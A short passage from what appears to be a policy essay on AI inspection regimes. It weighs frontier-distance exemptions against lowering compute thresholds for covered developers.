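Another option is to inspect only developers within a set distance of the frontier, for example six months. Small companies could then remain exempt however cheap training became. On Raschka's figures, both Moonshot and Amazon would be covered. But a lab seven months behind would escape inspection while building models as capable as those that had worried governments seven months earlier. If the danger depends on what a model can do rather than on who is ahead, negotiators would have to lower the computing threshold anyway. They could publish the schedule of reductions in advance and let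 newly covered companies start with a simple declaration, so that small firms would know what they were agreeing to.
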